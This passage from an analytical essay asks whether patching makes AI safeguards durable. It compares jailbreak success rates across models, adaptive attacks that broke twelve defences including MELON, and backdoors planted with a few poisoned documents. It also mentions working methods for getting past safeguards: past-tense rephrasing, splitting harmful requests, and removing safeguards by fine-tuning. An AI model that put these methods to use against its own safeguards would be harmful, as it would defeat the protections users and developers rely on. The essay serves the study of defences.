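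Franco found a similar gap. Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play, worked in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A search that kept revising its prompts worked in 8.5% and 5.0%, respectively. Rando and colleagues warn against treating progress on average attacks as progress on the worst ones. A developer who tested only the fixed disguises would make that mistake.

A newer model may not keep its predecessor's gains. On the two kinds of attack that Franco tried on all three models, the success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on Fable 5.1. But Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the rise might reflect a better attacker, a weaker defence or both.

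Rando and colleagues' complaint about unannounced updates overlaps with the claim about patchability. Schwinn and colleagues describe an attack that researchers developed on open models in 2023 and that also worked on companies' hosted models. Some hosted models soon resisted it, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had fixed the weakness or merely hidden it. Easy patching obstructs agreement here only because the companies don't say what they changed.

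### Simpler problems

Schwinn and colleagues think researchers should work on narrower problems whose results are easy to measure. For example, a developer could train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists and could recognise one without a judge. Schwinn and colleagues also want companies to give researchers access to versions of hosted models that stay unchanged for a guaranteed period, so that patches don't interfere with measurements.

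One objection is that a defence can do well on a narrow problem and fail in the real world. People found that putting a harmful request in the past tense got it past most leading models, a weakness that automatic attacks had missed. Some researchers also argue that studying real threats instead of toy ones means accepting vague problems.

Research on image models suggests that simplifying the problem mainly helps researchers agree on how well defenses work. A fixed limit on how much an image can be altered and a shared set of attacks made results much more reliable, but the best models still fail on more than a quarter of slightly altered images.

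In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues predicted that outsiders would be unlikely to break large numbers of language-model defences, as they had done with image defences, because the attacks were slow and took substantial resources. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language-model defences. The prediction was right about the resources, since the study needed several companies and a large public competition. In a selected part of the study, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

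Software may soon make such retests much easier. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to break published image defences. The best agent had a success rate of 21%, and today's agents are far more capable. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents working without human help had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. These attacks need access to the model's weights, so they are more useful to a developer testing a defence than to an ordinary chatbot user. If such attacks become routine, a weak defence could fail before publication however easy it is to patch.

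### Blocking, layering and secrecy

Some researchers expect jailbreaks to be easier to stop than adversarial images. As Rando and colleagues describe this view, an image classifier has to recognise guacamole and never mistake a cat for it, while a chatbot just has to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Schwinn and colleagues add that a filter can check a chatbot's answer for harm, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label.

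Progress with classifier safeguards gives this view some support. For example, the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The view applies best to subjects where few honest users need the blocked answer, and less well to computer security, as the new classifier for Fable 5 showed. Rando and colleagues also note that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions.

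This is a form of the patchability argument, since it means that developers can block some behaviour with little harm to normal use.

Another possibility is that several layers of defence, some of them secret, are enough. Nasr and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of what secrecy adds. MELON, one of the twelve defences, compares a model's normal behaviour with its behaviour under a hidden prompt. On a Llama model, their attack succeeded 76% of the time when they used no knowledge of MELON and 95% when they took its design into account. They also got past combinations of several filters.

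So secrecy made this defence somewhat harder to beat, but it still wasn't hard. Rando and colleagues accept that layered defences protect users but object that complex, secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test. A company might reasonably accept that difficulty if it cares more about deterring attackers than about convincing researchers.

### Who can still respond

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that protected photographs fail because the defender moves first. The same explanation fits released weights, where the developer also moves first and safeguards have kept failing. Published image defences are similar because they stay fixed while other researchers study them.

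Backdoors are the clearest exception. The developer moves last and ought to win, but moving last helps only if the developer knows what to respond to, and they may not know the trigger or even that there is one.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider a protective tool that would use secret random choices for each user, so that a company couldn't learn to undo one person's alterations by studying another's. Nobody had designed such a tool when they wrote. The company would still move last, and they expected that it would defeat even this tool if it waited for better models.

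The order of moves is also a poor guide to how long people will trust a defence. Attackers had the last move against TAR from the day of its release, yet it still looked strong for four months. The quality of the original tests explains that delay better.

### Two matched comparisons

Hosted and released models can face much the same attack, but only the host can respond to it. Murphy and colleagues removed hosted models' safeguards by fine-tuning, and they point out that this attack would remain possible even if companies completely solved prompt-based jailbreaks.

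In the earlier example of a novice who needs 90 answers, the host's daily patches meant 210 hours of searching for jailbreaks. With a downloaded copy of the same model, the search would take seven hours, because one jailbreak would last for the whole project. Patchability makes a large difference to deterrence in this example, provided that the attacker can't get round each patch with a small change.

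Developers could directly measure how well a patch for one attack blocks similar ones. Clymer and colleagues suggest that when testers find a jailbreak, the developer should edit it into many variants and give each one to a different member of the red team. If the variants stopped working soon after the first patch, the developer would know that the patch worked well beyond the original jailbreak.

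Hosting has the opposite effect on agreement, because outsiders can't repeat a test on a chatbot that keeps changing.

Malicious and protective poisoning both alter data that a developer later collects, and in both cases the developer can respond while the altered copies stay the same. Yet developers can overcome the protection on photographs with a little extra training, but may not notice a backdoor planted with 250 documents.

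In both cases the order of moves is the same, and the developer can easily respond to an alteration it understands. The results most likely differ because the developer knows more about the image alterations. Fawkes and Glaze are public, so a company can run them on its own pictures and learn what the alterations look like, but a malicious poisoner has no reason to release a tool. The poisoner also needs only a few successful documents, whereas someone using Fawkes can be identified from a single unaltered photograph.

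The match is imperfect because the backdoor experiments mostly used text and the two kinds of poisoner have different goals. But hash checks succeed without any knowledge of the poison, which supports the same conclusion.

### What gets published

All these comparisons rely on published work, which probably understates how often patches succeed. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Security conferences and journals published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers, while AI venues published nearly equal numbers of each. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 400 papers on language-model attacks and more than 200 on defences from 2023 to 2025.

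Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish than defences because an attack has to work only once, while reviewers expect a defence to work against many attacks and on many models. Companies also have little reason to describe their repairs. If a company permanently blocks a jailbreak the day it learns of it, there may never be a paper about it.

Zhang's count covers only work that the reviews cite. It also depends on which side one considers the attacker, since it treats tools that protect people from face recognition as attacks.

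Other habits make defences look better than they are. Carlini and Rando's team notes that academics don't usually regard breaking one defence as a research contribution, so researchers tend to publish breaks of eight to thirteen defences at a time. A single break can be quick. The one in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) took two and a half hours from first reading the code, which the paper describes as not unusual. A defence may therefore have no published break only because nobody has spent a few hours attacking it.

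Corrections don't always reach later papers, either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports many examples of new defences that built on ones other researchers had already broken.

Designers also have a reason not to test their own defences thoroughly. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, estimated that three leading machine-learning conferences were each receiving 50 to 100 papers on image defences. A team that breaks its own defence after six months' work usually has nothing to publish. He doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately testing badly, but good tests take time and at best give the team a negative result.

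Selective publication could create a false sense of security even if most teams tested fairly well. Suppose 100 teams each build a defence that doesn't work, and each has a 90% chance of discovering that. On average, 90 teams give up and ten publish. Outsiders then break all ten published defences, which makes the field look careless.

This does not involve patching, so it could also happen with images, chatbots or released weights. It mostly did not happen in Go because Tseng and colleagues were able to publish a paper whose main finding was that their own defences had failed.

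### How long defences survive

No one seems to have systematically recorded how long published machine-learning defences last. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defences from leading venues that later attacks got past, but calculating a survival rate would also require knowing how many other defences researchers had seriously tested.

Cryptography has better data. In 2017, NIST published 69 complete proposals for encryption and signature systems meant to resist quantum computers. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) tracked these proposals as originally published, ignoring later changes. He counted a proposal as broken if researchers had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher.

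Researchers broke 20 of the 69 proposals during the first round of NIST's contest. By November 2023, according to Bernstein's summary, 48% of the 69 had been broken, including 25% of those still unbroken when the first round ended. The figure was higher, 36%, for the proposals NIST chose for the second round, so expert selection didn't guarantee safety. One of these, SIKE, had advanced to the fourth round a few weeks before researchers broke it.

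These proposals had a precise security goal and attracted expert attackers, and Bernstein's method excluded patches. About half failed anyway, some of them years later. Cryptography differs from machine learning in many ways, but this is further evidence that designs can look secure for a long time without anyone patching them.

Machine-learning conferences could build a similar record by keeping the code and weights of every defence submitted to them and logging each successful attack. They would have to improve on current practice, because when Carlini and colleagues assembled their benchmark, they found 211 distinct papers on image defences with public code but could run the code from only 46.
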